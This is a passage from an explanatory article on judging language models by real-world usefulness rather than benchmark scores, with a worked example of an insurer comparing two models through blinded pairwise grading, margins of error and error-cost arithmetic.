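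Such studies take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. To save time, Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest simulating users with language models, after checking the simulations against data from real deployments. That check is essential because simulated patients poorly predicted how real participants would do in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues.

The 28 cases behind the proposal are also limited evidence about language models. Several concern other systems, including an algorithm that predicted patients' healthcare costs, classifiers for chest X-rays, heart monitors, COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and a tool that scores tenants. Mondal and Bhardwaj also collected the cases as examples of benchmark scores not matching usefulness, so they can't show how often this happens.

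### How an organisation can choose between two models

Public scores are good enough for a shortlist. For example, an insurer choosing a model to draft replies to customers can use them to narrow its choice to two, then compare those two on its own work.

The insurer first draws 400 requests at random from the past three months, with their attachments and the company's standing instructions. Random sampling gives the set the right mix of tasks. Rare but dangerous requests belong in a separate set so that they don't distort the main result. Each model writes one reply to each request, with the settings staff would use. The insurer keeps the requests private so that they don't end up in training data.

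Claims handlers then see the two replies side by side, in random order and without the models' names, and choose the one they would rather send. A specialist separately checks the facts and marks serious errors, because handlers may prefer a confident reply that is wrong. Two handlers should grade some of the same pairs. If they rarely agree, the insurer needs clearer criteria before it continues. An AI judge can do some of the grading, but only after its choices match the handlers' on a sample.

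For n comparisons and a win rate of p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96·√( p(1 − p)/n )

Near a win rate of 50%, this gives a margin of 9.8 points for 100 comparisons, 4.9 for 400 and about 2.5 for 1,600. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. Each comparison must use a different request, since grading the same pair ten times doesn't count as ten comparisons. With 400 comparisons, the insurer has only about a 50% chance of detecting a model whose true win rate is 55%. It would need about 780 for an 80% chance.

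Suppose the results look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies preferred | 224 (56%) | 176 (44%) |
| Average time to correct and send | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Serious errors | 12 (3%) | 4 (1%) |

A's win rate is between about 51% and 61%, so handlers probably do prefer it. But if a handler's time costs €0.80 a minute and a serious error costs €200, each reply costs 6 × 0.80 + 0.03 × 200 = €10.80 with A and 7 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 200 = €7.60 with B. A saves €0.80 of working time per reply and makes two more serious errors per hundred, so B is cheaper whenever an error costs more than €40. (The insurer should add the price of each model if they differ.)

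The error counts are less certain than the win rate. If the 16 errors occurred on different requests and the models were equally prone to them, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen about 8% of the time. Even a model with no serious errors in 400 replies could have a true error rate of up to about 0.75%. Since the decision depends on these errors, the insurer should test more of the requests likely to cause them before choosing B.

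This comparison shows which model is better, but not whether either is better than working without one. To find out, the insurer can randomly assign new requests to A, B or no model for a month, and compare total handling time, errors and complaints. Some months later, it should also check how well staff handle requests on their own. If it saves the original 400 requests, it can rerun them whenever the developer updates the model.
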